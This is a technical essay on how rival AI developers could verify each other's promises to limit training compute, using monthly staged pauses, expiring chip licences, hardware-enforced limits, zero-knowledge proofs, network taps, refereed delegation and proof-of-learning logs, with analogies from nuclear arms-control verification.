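Fair exchange assumes that each party can recognise what it is supposed to get. Pagnia and colleagues include this in their definition as a function that compares an item with its description. B can check a signature this way, but it can't check that A restricted its training for a month, because nothing A delivers would look different if it had trained on another cluster. Having a trusted third party pass items between A and B would not solve this, because someone would still have to look for the other cluster.

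### A mutual pause, month by month

For clusters that both sides know about, A and B can limit their losses by pausing one month at a time. On the first of each month, they exchange signed statements and evidence of what their clusters did, and each decides whether to continue. Pagnia and colleagues describe a similar method, gradual exchange, for continuous services such as a communication link. Each side provides a small portion at a time, so an interruption gives neither much of an advantage.

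This makes signing first less risky. If B signs in January and A doesn't, B can withdraw on 1 February, having lost at most a month of training. That is about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP on either cluster, a quarter of the full run. B may be willing to take that risk without a post office.

The method works only if a month's cheating is discovered at the end of that month. A's statements on 1 April and 1 May, during its secret run, were false, and B accepted both, so the effective step for B was 87 days. Weekly statements would not have shortened the step without evidence good enough to reveal the run.

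The steps also need to have nearly equal value. Suppose A installs another 25,000 chips in September. It can now do 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, so it has twice as much to gain from cheating in October as it had in March. B might then ask for shorter steps, which would require more frequent checks.

December causes a different problem. If the pause ends on the 31st and B discovers a December violation in January, B has no further months of restraint to withhold. A therefore has less reason to behave in December. If B expects A to cheat in December, B has less reason to behave in November, and so on back through the earlier months. The reasoning resembles the last-message argument, but it shows only that the incentive to comply weakens, since A and B may have other dealings they want to protect. They can reduce the problem by leaving the end date open.

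Monthly steps do not prevent A from using an undeclared cluster. With 5,000 undeclared chips of the same kind, equal to a fifth of its known total, A could do 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP over the year even if all twelve of its statements about the known cluster were true.

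## Checks that run during training: chip licences and zero-knowledge proofs

A weekly licence for A's chips would cut off a secret run soon after B noticed it. Researchers have worked out how such licences could work, and in June 2026 three cryptography and policy researchers proposed a way for A to prove during training that it is keeping to a limit. Both designs are closer to a self-enforcing protocol than monthly statements are.

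### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip works only until it has used up the allowance in a signed licence, and then stops until its owner supplies another. The chip needs no connection to the issuer, because the owner can pass the licence files along. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version that a chip maker could deliver as an update to the firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. For A's cluster it would work like this:

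1. A sends the identity numbers of its 25,000 chips to the issuer. For each chip, the issuer signs a small file containing the chip's number, a serial number for the licence and a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
2. The chip compares the file with its own number and checks the signature against a public key stored in the firmware. The serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used, so A can't use a licence twice.
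3. The chip adds the cycles to its allowance and subtracts them as they pass. Petrie's example licence covers 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.65 billion cycles per second.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for a new licence. In the version that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, it may instead carry on at reduced capacity until A renews.

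B cannot rely on sending a "stop" message when it discovers a violation, because A controls the cables and could block the message. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that withholding a licence renewal is the only reliable way to switch off somebody else's chip.

A could prepare for that by saving up licences. Four weeks' worth would let its cluster do another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. Petrie suggests that each chip sign a report of the licences it has used, which the issuer would check before granting more.

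The bigger problem for A and B is that clock cycles measure time. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. A chip uses up its allowance equally fast whether it trains a model or answers customers' questions, and whether it runs at 40% of its peak speed or 80%. Since B can't see the utilisation, it would have to assume 100% to set a safe allowance. At that speed, A's cluster reaches 10^26 FLOP in 47 days. If A were honest and ran at 40%, it would have done only 4 × 10^25 FLOP by then, but its chips would still stop. To be less strict, B needs evidence of what the chips have been doing, which the licence doesn't provide.

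### Who signs the licences?

Licensing needs two signing keys, the chip maker's for firmware and the issuer's for licences. Anyone who obtained either key could keep A's chips running. Petrie advises against letting the chip maker decide who gets a licence, and suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or perhaps from two thirds of an approved group, for each licence.

A and B could do without a regulator if B issued A's licences and A issued B's. But each could then shut down the other's whole business over any quarrel, even one unrelated to training. Fear of retaliation might restrain them, or retaliation might shut down both clusters. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This doesn't work with only two parties, because A would have to approve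 its own shutdown. A and B would need outsiders to approve enforcement, which would make the licensing an arbitrated protocol.

In 2024 the licensing firmware was only a design, but Petrie inferred from a product brief that Nvidia's H100 already had some of the parts: signed firmware, protection against reinstalling old versions, and memory that an owner can't easily alter. He guessed that a first version would take about three months to develop and a sturdier one six months, with better-protected hardware to follow in two to four years. Firmware alone leaves chips open to physical attack, though he thought such attacks might be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

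### FlexHEG: a rule built into the hardware

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would replace the simple meter with a second processor that can monitor the AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the outside world, with both inside a sealed enclosure. Tampering with the enclosure would trigger a mechanism that erases their secret data, including the key that signs their reports. The mechanism could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

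The guarantee processors could count the FLOP used for each model by producing a signed receipt for each result. Suppose A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, makes two copies, trains each with another 10^25 FLOP, and then merges them. The merged model has used 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the two copies' totals would count the shared training twice and give 1.4 × 10^26, over the limit of 10^26. The receipts therefore have to record where each result came from as well as how much computation went into it. Encryption would let B learn that the total is below the limit without learning the total itself.

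The same hardware could either report that A has passed the limit or block the operation that would take A past it. Petrie and colleagues also describe a middle course, which they call a binding commitment. A would commit its own chips to the limit for a fixed period, during which even A couldn't revoke the commitment, and the chips would prove to B that A had made it.

One side still has to commit first, so the proposed solution is for A and B to take turns committing part of their hardware. If each commits 2,500 chips at a time, neither ever has more than a tenth of its cluster committed without a matching commitment from the other. They could also promise to renew well before the old commitment ends. If A's commitment lasts until 31 December and A misses a renewal due on 1 November, B gets two months' warning that A may be planning to leave, and A's chips remain committed during those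 months.

In theory this improves on a self-enforcing protocol, because the forbidden training never happens and B has nothing to detect. But Petrie and colleagues themselves write that the mechanisms would "act as a trusted third party". A and B have to trust the enclosure, the processor, the factories that make them, and whoever can change the rules.

The report proposes earning that trust through an open-source design, monitored supply chains, and laboratories that take sample devices apart. If 1% of A's chips were rigged and B could recognise a rigged one, taking apart 300 chips chosen at random would give B about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). A would lose those chips, which make up 1.2% of its cluster. But rigged chips are difficult to recognise, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open problem.

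Control of the rules is just as sensitive. Guarantee processors might require an update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Updates could need approval from the chip's owner alone or from a large group of states. If A and B both have to sign each update, a disagreement could stop both clusters. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips fall back on baseline rules that always allow small jobs and approved models. But nobody could reliably force owners to install a later correction to the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open.

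None of these proposals presents a complete FlexHEG as a working product. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them "conceptual hardware modules". An early version might combine Confidential Computing, the nearest existing technology, with a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server, and rely on locks, seals and cameras for protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers designs that build new parts into the chip, add them to existing hardware, or change only the firmware or software. A highly secure version could take several years. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, determined states could get around both chip-based checks and external monitoring devices.

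### A proof that A followed its plan

Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce how much B has to rely on hardware, but they require far more computation. A proof system restates a computation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers, and the prover has to show that they all hold. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an earlier estimate, which they attribute to Baker and colleagues, that this would multiply the computation needed for training by about 5 × 10^5. At that rate, a 116-day run on A's cluster would take nearly 160,000 years.

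Earlier systems also replace the chips' fractional arithmetic with whole-number approximations, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips carried out.

The June 2026 design keeps the original arithmetic and proves only selected parts of it. It has five stages, with A as the trainer and B as the auditor.

1. Before training, A hashes a detailed specification of one training step, which covers the model's layers, the rounding rules and the order of the data. A also makes Merkle trees of its dataset and starting weights, combines everything into one sealed record, and publishes it. B never sees the specification itself.
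2. B picks random items from the sealed dataset. A runs one complete training step on them and proves that the items came from that dataset and that the step followed the specification. Because B chooses the items after A has sealed everything, A can't prepare the result in advance.
3. During the run, A's chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and A publishes the hashes as a chain. A network tap separately hashes the traffic between servers. Without the tap, A might be able to publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
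4. B challenges A by naming a step, a set of results, and some random entries within it. A loads the saved weights, repeats the work on its own chips, and proves that the entries match the hashes and follow from the specification.
5. Each proof includes a running total of the compute so far.

If F(t) is the total after step t and f(t) is the compute in that step, the last stage requires

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ the limit.

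Suppose each of A's steps takes 10^21 FLOP and A has promised to stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A reaches that total after 90,000 steps. Its chips can still carry out another step, but no valid proof can exist that the step was allowed.

### How much can a few samples show?

Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a sum of many products. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, as their example. One matrix multiplication in that model takes about 5.5 × 10^11 multiplications and additions.

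Freivalds' algorithm is a shortcut for checking the answer. It tests whether X times Y equals Z by choosing a random column of numbers r and comparing X(Yr) with Zr. This takes only a few hundred million operations in the example. But the two calculations add up numbers in different orders, so rounding can make their results differ even if A is honest.

The new design instead recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result, in the same order as the chips did, which takes about 75 million multiplications. If a fraction f of the entries is wrong, k random checks all miss the error with probability (1 − f)^k, which is about 10^−20 when f is 1% and k is 4,605.

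The design covers whole steps much less thoroughly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete step of the example model would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000, even with sampling inside the step. Proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times their assumed training budget of $100 million, so B has to sample steps too. If 1% of the steps are false and B checks 1,000 of them, B has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing every false one. If only one step is false, B has a 1% chance of finding it.

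They describe the result as "detection-grade". Much of the difference from the old estimate arises because earlier systems prove every operation, while the new one saves most of the cost by proving far fewer. The budget is also tighter than the 1,000-step calculation suggests. It allows $326,000 for mostly small challenges, including only ten complete steps, whereas 1,000 complete steps would cost $14 million.

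Sampling works fairly well for checking a compute limit. One extra step of 10^21 FLOP is a hundred-thousandth of 10^26, so A would have to depart from the plan on a large scale to gain much. A bigger model would produce hashes that don't fit the specification, and extra steps would produce extra traffic, which the tap counts. If A trained on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks would catch it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). For twice the data, seven checks give a 99% chance of detection. The authors estimate that a set of checks aimed only at compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

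But the basic design doesn't establish where the starting weights came from. Any compute that A had already used to produce them elsewhere could be missing from the total, even if every proof about the declared run was valid.

### When B finds out

If A knew in advance which steps B would check, it could comply in those and cheat in the others. So B chooses a random seed, gives A a sealed record of it, and reveals the seed only after A's hashes are final. The seed determines which steps A must prove. In the version that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyse in most detail, this happens once, at the end of the run, which is too late for a self-enforcing protocol.

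They also outline a version that divides the run into windows. B could seal a new seed each Monday and open it on Sunday, once A's hashes for the week were final. A would have to answer before deleting the saved weights, and B would treat a missing answer as a violation. The main security calculation doesn't automatically apply to this version, because each window needs its own analysis.

A also needs storage for the weights. A one-trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. At 100 seconds per step, saving every step for a week would take about 12,000 terabytes. A could save fewer checkpoints and recompute the steps in between if it also recorded everything needed to repeat them exactly.

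### The estimates and what they leave out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the scheme to add about 2 to 10% overhead to training, which would lengthen A's 116-day run by roughly two to twelve days. Most of the overhead comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. They measured this part at 1.6 to 8.2%, but only for a model with seven billion weights on eight chips. They estimate that hashing adds another 0.5 to 1.5%.

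The figures are also based on one particular way of dividing a model among chips. With another common method, the settings that give repeatable results reduce communication speed inside a server by 64 to 89%. The authors think that custom software could remove most of this slowdown and that running computation at the same time might hide much of the rest, but they haven't tested this on a complete run.

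They estimate that a proof of concept developers could deploy would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for specialised verification chips. The schedule depends on coordinated progress on thirteen open problems. Engineers need a faster way to make one part of training repeatable and a reliable way to match the bytes on a cable with the numbers in A's calculations.

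The riskiest problem is proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to correct the weights. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The authors aim to do this for a model with one million weights, a millionth the size of A's model. They acknowledge that failure could force them to redesign the protocol.

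The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their weights for each token. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored attempts at a task, and training runs spread over several data centres. The tap can't capture traffic between chips in the same server. The authors think all of these can be added without starting again, but a working version of the present design would miss much of current AI development. The paper makes a strong case that the old cost estimate isn't a fundamental limit, but its case that a usable system is three years away is weaker.

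### Newer proof systems

Measurements of existing systems are less encouraging. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compared several provers, including VeriLoRA, which proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning, a kind of training that leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts only a small set of added weights. According to the figures they collected from VeriLoRA's developers, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to A's run, the proof would take more than 300 years on A's cluster.

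In Xia and colleagues' tests, a step on a 13-billion-weight model with a long input ran on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory but didn't fit on one with 40. Checking VeriLoRA's proofs took 14 to 31% as long as making them, so B would need substantial computers of its own.

Another fine-tuning system, VFT, takes a reported 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips, and can combine the proofs of many steps into a single certificate. The speeds reported for VFT and VeriLoRA come from different models, inputs and security settings, so they don't show that VFT is several times faster. Neither system proves the initial training of a large model.

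*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a set of sealed weights achieves a claimed value on chosen evaluation sequences, without proving each training step. Xia and colleagues note that the resources needed for the proof don't depend on how long the training took. The method can't enforce a compute limit, because A might reach the same value with 5 × 10^25 FLOP or, less efficiently, with 2 × 10^26, and the proof wouldn't distinguish between them. Proofs of this kind are more relevant to a promise about test scores.

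### What B still has to trust

The three questions about who can tell, when, and whose honesty matters have different answers for different parts of these designs.

| Part | Who can tell if A cheats? | When? | Whose honesty does B depend on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licence | The issuer, if it has other evidence | The chip stops when the allowance runs out | The issuer's and the firmware signer's |
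| FlexHEG limit | Nobody has to, if it works | The hardware blocks the operation beforehand | The hardware makers' and the rule-setters' |
| Zero-knowledge proof | B, from A's answer or failure to answer | After each window, or at the end of the run | Nobody's |
| Network tap | B, from a mismatch with A's hashes | As extra steps happen, or after a challenge | That of whoever makes, installs and guards the tap |

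The proof itself needs no trusted person, but it ties the declared run to real machines only if the tap recorded the traffic correctly.

The tap has to satisfy both sides, which is difficult because B doesn't want a device that A can control, and A doesn't want B's device copying its secrets. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' security analysis, the tap uses a secret key that B must not know, because B might otherwise be able to guess the contents of the traffic. The analysis assumes that A and the tap don't collude.

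For early use, the authors would accept a programmable network card instead of a separate tap, though B would then also be vulnerable to the card's maker. Xia and colleagues found no published design in which such a card hashes training data as it passes, so this easier option also still has to be built.

A and B could combine the proofs with licences. B would renew A's weekly licence only if A had answered the previous week's challenges correctly. A week of training on A's cluster is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If B took another week to check the answers while A kept training, a violation caught in the first check would gain A at most 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 12% of the threshold. Unlike the proofs alone, this arrangement would stop the run. B would still rely on whoever vouched for the tap and whoever could sign new firmware for A's chips.

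## Evidence that convinces someone who was not there

B would learn from the weekly challenges whether A was keeping its promise, but B might also have to persuade others. A could deny having given a wrong answer, or B could invent one as a pretext for cutting off A's chips. Evidence is transferable if it convinces someone who took no part in the exchange that produced it. An adjudicated protocol requires transferable evidence, which many good proofs don't provide.

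### A sensor in the other side's soil

This problem arose decades ago in nuclear arms control. To check a ban on underground tests, one state (the monitor) would bury seismometers in the territory of another (the host). The monitor worries that the host will alter the readings, and the host wants to read every message in case the instruments send the monitor other information. Other states worry that either of them might lie.

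One simple arrangement leaves the readings legible and adds an authentication code, a number that the sensor computes from the reading and a secret key it shares with the monitor. In a toy version, the sensor multiplies the reading by 17, adds 5, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. A tremor of magnitude 4.1, written as 41, gives 702, which leaves 96, so the sensor sends "41, 96". A host that changes 41 to 30 without knowing the key has one chance in 101 of guessing the right code, and real codes are far longer and so much harder to guess.

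This convinces the monitor but no one else. The monitor also knows the key, so it can work out that 50 goes with 47 and falsely accuse the host of a magnitude 5.0 explosion. An outsider who gets the key can confirm that "50, 47" is valid, but can't tell whether the sensor or the monitor produced it. If the host has the key as well, any of the three could have produced it.

Digital signatures separate the ability to sign a message from the ability to check the signature. In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie credits this separation with making it possible to sign a purely digital message. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, therefore recommended public-key methods for treaties with many members.

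But if the monitor created the private key inside the sensor, it may have kept a copy, and the host can say so whenever a reading looks bad. After nearly two decades of work on the problem, Sandia chained together several authentication channels, each contributed by a different party (Simmons, 1988, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*).

In such a chain for A's cluster, a counter might produce a weekly total of FLOP and send it through three units, supplied by B, A and an outside panel. B's unit signs the total, A's unit signs the total and B's signature, and the panel's unit signs everything so far. A report is valid only with all three signatures. B may have kept a copy of its own key, but it can't forge A's signature, and A and the panel together can't forge B's. Each party therefore has to trust only the unit it supplied. B can't discredit old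 reports by publishing its own key, because A and the panel still have their own signatures. A state that supplied no unit has to believe that at least one of the three suppliers was honest.

Simmons assumed that the sensor itself was sound and considered only tampering with the data. But if A connects the counter to only half its chips, the chain will deliver authentic reports of the wrong total. The network taps proposed for AI clusters would have the same problem. Physical protection helps a little. In a design by Sandia National Laboratories (2019), each sensor signs its data at the source, numbers its messages, and sits in an enclosure that destroys the private key if opened.

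### Proofs that persuade only the person present

A video of the game with the red and green balls would show someone giving twenty correct answers in a row. It wouldn't convince a stranger, because the two players could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. The friend who hid the balls knows they didn't, but can't prove it to the stranger.

*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, says cryptographers often want this property. Its example uses square roots, and a simplified version with small numbers shows how to fake the record. Both sides divide by 77 and keep the remainder. A claims to know a square root of 23, and it does, because 10 × 10 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.

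A picks a random number, 5, and sends B two numbers: 5 × 5 = 25, and 36, which is the remainder when 25 × 23 = 575 is divided by 77. B may ask for a square root of either. If B asks about 25, A answers 5. If B asks about 36, A answers 5 × 10 = 50, and B can check that 50 × 50 = 2,500 also leaves a remainder of 36. Neither answer alone reveals the 10. An impostor can prepare for one question but not both, so each round catches it half the time, as in the game with the balls.

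B can forge such a round without A. B first decides that the question will be about 36, because B knows that 6 × 6 = 36. B then looks for a number that leaves 36 when multiplied by 23, and finds 25. The forged record contains 25, 36, a question about 36, and the answer 6. It passes every check, although B never knew a root of 23. The real exchange persuaded B because A didn't know which question was coming, but nothing in the record proves that A didn't know.

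### A record anyone could write

The same difficulty affects a well-known design for inspecting nuclear warheads. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston sought to let an inspector confirm that a warhead matches a reference warhead without learning anything about how either is built. They published the approach in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

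The host fires neutrons through each warhead at an array of detectors, where they form bubbles. The bubble pattern would reveal the warhead's internal structure, so the host puts some bubbles in each detector beforehand. If it expects 620 at one spot, it preloads 380, and that spot ends up with the agreed total of 1,000. The host offers the detectors in pairs, and the inspector chooses at the last moment which of each pair goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test. To pass off a fake, the host would have to preload the two detectors differently and guess the inspector's choice.

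Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, calculate the odds of catching a fake in a version that uses whole radiographs. One random choice between two objects again catches a fake only half the time, so the inspector would have to repeat the test. Testing many objects together is more efficient. If the host prepares 26 negatives for a reference and 25 test items, one of them a fake with its own special negative, the inspector has a 1 in 26 chance of pairing the fake with that negative, so the host gets caught 96% of the time.

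After a successful inspection, the inspector has a list of numbers close to 1,000, most of them within about 32 of it because of random noise. The protocol is deliberately designed so that the inspector can predict this result, which means the list reveals nothing about the warhead's design. But it also means that anybody could produce such a list on a laptop, without a warhead or a neutron source, so the list can't convince a third state.

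Marleau and colleagues, a Sandia group that reviewed the proposal, note that in arms control, contrary to cryptographers' usual preference, both parties want to show others that the test succeeded. Those others may want to know that the two parties didn't fake it together.

A failed inspection has the opposite problem of revealing too much. When the counts don't come to 1,000, the leftover pattern exposes part of the preload, and with it part of the warhead's design. This could happen even to an honest host, if the warhead was slightly out of line with the detectors. An inspector who published proof of the failure would also be publishing secret design information. The Sandia group suggests shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles to hide where the mismatches were, but they aren't sure the remaining numbers would be harmless.

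### Making a proof portable

Signing each question and answer together, as in the live check, helps make a record transferable, because A can't later deny giving a wrong answer. This is enough when A and B are opponents and the judge suspects only that one of them is lying.

A signed record of an exchange between developers A and B isn't enough to convince a third developer, C, if A and B might be lying together. Suppose they want to reassure C that they have both paused training. They could invent a successful exchange and sign it. C needs to know that A committed itself before it saw the question, which requires a reliable date and an unpredictable question. A could publish its pair of numbers in a public log on Monday and take the question from Tuesday's lottery draw. C can then check the date and the question by relying on the log and the lottery instead of on B.

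Cryptographers usually generate the questions with a hash function. A prepares many pairs of numbers, hashes them all together, and treats each binary digit of the result as a question about one pair. Changing any number changes the questions unpredictably, so A can't work backwards as the forger did above. This makes the proof non-interactive, meaning that A can write it alone and anyone can check it years later.

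However, A can make unlimited attempts in private, whereas an impostor gets only one try when B asks the questions live. With twenty pairs, an impostor who keeps generating new sets will find one whose questions they can answer after about a million tries, which takes a computer very little time. A portable proof therefore needs many more pairs. With 128, the expected number of tries is about 3.4 × 10^38, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion tries per second.

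Evidence that convinces outsiders gives A less confidentiality. The proof still hides A's weights, but B can now forward it to a journalist, a regulator or A's biggest customer, and A can't dismiss it as B's invention. A may be happy for proof of a good test score to circulate, but it will be less happy if B shares a signed wrong answer caused by a software bug.

Szabo describes designated confirmer signatures, which restrict the audience because only people chosen by the signer can verify them. A could name the members of the panel, and a competitor who got hold of the document would learn nothing from the signature. Another option is to restrict the contents. The Red Box, a device described in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, confirms that readings come from genuine instruments and signs them. The host can then review the readings and black out parts before passing them on, and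 the monitor can still rely on the authenticity of what it receives.

More ambitiously, the parties could audit each other's sealed logs without seeing the entries. *The God Protocols* (Szabo, 1997) explains that in such an audit the parties run a shared computation that reveals only its result, such as whether the books match a log sealed earlier and add up correctly. When it was written, some versions needed a network message for every arithmetic step. That rules out repeating any training this way, but A's 116-day run has only seventeen weekly totals to add up.

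### Finding one false step among a million

If A signed false totals, a secret audit would miss the error, because it only adds up the totals it is given. To catch it, someone has to work out what the computation should have produced, and a judge is unlikely to have the computing cluster to do that. Even with a hundred chips like A's, repeating a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 79 years.

Refereed delegation avoids this by having the parties to a dispute do nearly all the work. It began as a method for a customer with a weak computer who hires several powerful servers. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed that the customer can identify the correct answer if at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be.

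Take a training run of 1,048,576 steps. A claims that it ends in one set of weights. Another party, which had the same program, data and starting weights, says that it ends in a different set. They agree about the beginning and disagree about the end, so there must be a first step at which their calculations diverge. The referee finds it as follows:

1. The referee asks each party for a hash of the complete state of the calculation after step 524,288, the halfway point.
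2. If the hashes match, the parties still agreed at that point and the dispute lies in the second half. If they differ, it lies in the first half.
3. The referee asks about the midpoint of the disputed half, and so on. Each question halves the range, and because 2^20 = 1,048,576, twenty questions narrow it to one step.
4. The parties now agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it. The referee obtains the earlier state, checks it against the agreed hash, and carries out the step.

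A dishonest party can't avoid exposure by giving false hashes. After each question, the remaining range still starts with a state on which the parties agree and ends with one on which they disagree. An honest party's hashes are all correct, so repeating the last remaining step must expose the other party. With a hundred chips like A's, the referee could repeat that step in about 40 minutes. If both parties have signed their hashes, any outsider with access to the disputed state can repeat it too.

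*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti et al., 2013) reports that a prototype for ordinary Windows programs proved practical in tests on commercial cloud servers. Training a large model is harder to check, since one step can involve many gigabytes of data and more memory than the referee has. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts the method by continuing the search inside the disputed step until it reaches a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. This reduces the referee's work by roughly another factor of a hundred.

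The referee often doesn't have to do even that much arithmetic. If the parties disagree about which operation belongs at that point, the referee looks it up in the agreed program. If they disagree about an input from the previous checkpoint, the honest party can prove its version with a Merkle tree. The referee has to calculate only when the parties agree on the operation and its inputs but disagree about the output.

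Verde also drops the strict halving. Hashes are short, so each party can send about a hundred per round, and searching a million steps takes three rounds instead of twenty. During training, the parties save only a hundred checkpoints. If a dispute arises, they repeat the disputed hundredth of the run and save finer checkpoints within it. The repeated work is just over 1% of the run, or a little more than a day on A's cluster. For a model with a trillion weights, a hundred checkpoints would take at least 200 terabytes. Saving only twenty would cut the storage to a fifth but raise the repeated work to more than 5% of the run.

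### What the referee needs

Refereed delegation requires at least one honest party. If every party has the wrong answer, the referee will still eliminate all but one and accept the remaining party's answer. Arun and colleagues add that the parties shouldn't share a data centre, where one fault could give them all the same wrong result.

The arithmetic must also be exactly reproducible. Otherwise, rounding differences between chips will give two honest parties different hashes, and the referee will wrongly find one of them dishonest. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes different types of chip do the sums in the same order. Training a one-billion-weight model this way took 67% longer on one data-centre chip and 374% longer on a smaller one. So far RepOps covers only 32-bit calculations on a single chip. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, mostly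 with shorter numbers, which Arun and colleagues leave to future work.

They estimate a total overhead of less than tenfold, including these delays and running everything twice. By comparison, producing a cryptographic proof takes at least ten thousand times as much computing as the computation itself.

The hardest condition for A and B to meet is that somebody other than A must be able to run the computation. B has a big enough cluster but isn't allowed to see A's data. A neutral laboratory might be allowed to see it but wouldn't have a big enough cluster. The referee in Verde also has access to the model's structure, starting weights and training data, so A would accept only a referee it trusted with its secrets.

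A more realistic use is to settle an argument over a small part of the run. If a laboratory repeats the stretch between two of A's thousand checkpoints and gets a different result, A may reply that the laboratory made the mistake. The stretch is about 1,050 steps, so eleven questions would find the step where they disagree. This also protects A from a false accusation, because an accuser who made up the mismatch would lose once the questions reached that step. The method can't show that A's chips did nothing else, since it only compares two accounts of the same computation.

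### When an answer goes missing

In all these cases, the parties produce something a judge can examine. Suppose instead that B sends A a challenge at 10:00 with a deadline of 11:00. At noon, B says A never answered. A says it answered at 10:40 and shows the judge a correct, signed answer.

A could have written that answer at 11:30. A trustworthy timestamp from 10:40 would rule this out, but it would not prove that A sent the answer by then. B has no evidence, because there is nothing to sign when a message never arrives. If the connection failed, both may be telling the truth.

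Numbering messages, as Sandia's sensors do, helps expose gaps in the record. If B holds messages 41 and 43 from A, then A presumably wrote a message 42. But A may have skipped 42 on purpose, B may have deleted it, or the network may have lost it.

A receipt would help, but B can refuse to sign one, as it could with Micali's certified email, and then claim that there was nothing to acknowledge. If A won't continue until B signs, B can halt the whole arrangement by refusing. Szabo calls protocols that one participant can stop this way "fail-stop", and considers them acceptable where the others can find a new partner and start again, which A and B cannot do.

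Verde avoids the problem because both parties send their hashes directly to the referee, who can see which of them has stopped responding. A and B could do something similar for disputes only. If B complained of a missing answer, the panel would send A the same challenge again and receive the reply directly. Nobody would need to establish what happened at 10:40, and the panel would have no work as long as the messages got through.

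This works for a question such as "what were the weights after step 500?", provided that A has kept the data. It fails if the challenge was meant to establish what A's chips were doing between ten and eleven, because A could compute the answer afterwards on chips that had been busy with something else. For those challenges, A could post its answers on a public board, as it could its notices of large runs, encrypted so that only B can read them. An answer would count only if it appeared there by the deadline. A would bear the risk of a failed connection, and B could no longer pretend that a posted answer was missing. Both would depend on whoever runs the board to record the time honestly.

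## Checking a training run afterwards from sealed records

If A seals detailed records while it trains, B can wait until the run is over, pick some of the records at random and have the work they describe repeated. B then doesn't have to query A's chips every hour. This is the main adjudicated way to verify a promise about compute on clusters that A has declared.

### From training logs to network taps

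Jia and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 as proof-of-learning. The developer logs its checkpoints and the data it used between them, and a verifier repeats parts of the training and compares the results with the logged checkpoints. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit applied this kind of check to rules on large training runs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced proof-of-training-data the same year, in which the verifier looks for signs that a model has overfitted the examples it saw most recently, as evidence of what it trained on.

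Early schemes could be forged. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a cheat builds a log that passes the check with less work than honest training takes. Later designs still repeat logged work but check it differently. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the log of proof-of-learning but compares gradients, the corrections that training computes for the weights, instead of the weights. Su, Yao and colleagues also designed an attack that uses knowledge of the checking rule to stay just within it. The attack got past proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each, but never got past OVIG. For agreements between rivals, newer proposals put taps on the developer's cables instead of relying on the developer to keep its own log.

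### Taps, hashes and a closed room

The most complete proposal of this kind comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The aim is a system that A could add to its existing chips within weeks or months, from parts already on sale, ideally for less than 1% of what the chips cost. It separates capturing evidence, which happens all the time, from examining it, which happens rarely. Capture works like this:

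1. Guards and cameras watch a perimeter around A's chips, and every cable that crosses it runs through a network tap. The tap doesn't interpret the traffic. It hashes packets, the small pieces in which networks carry data, in groups, whatever they contain.
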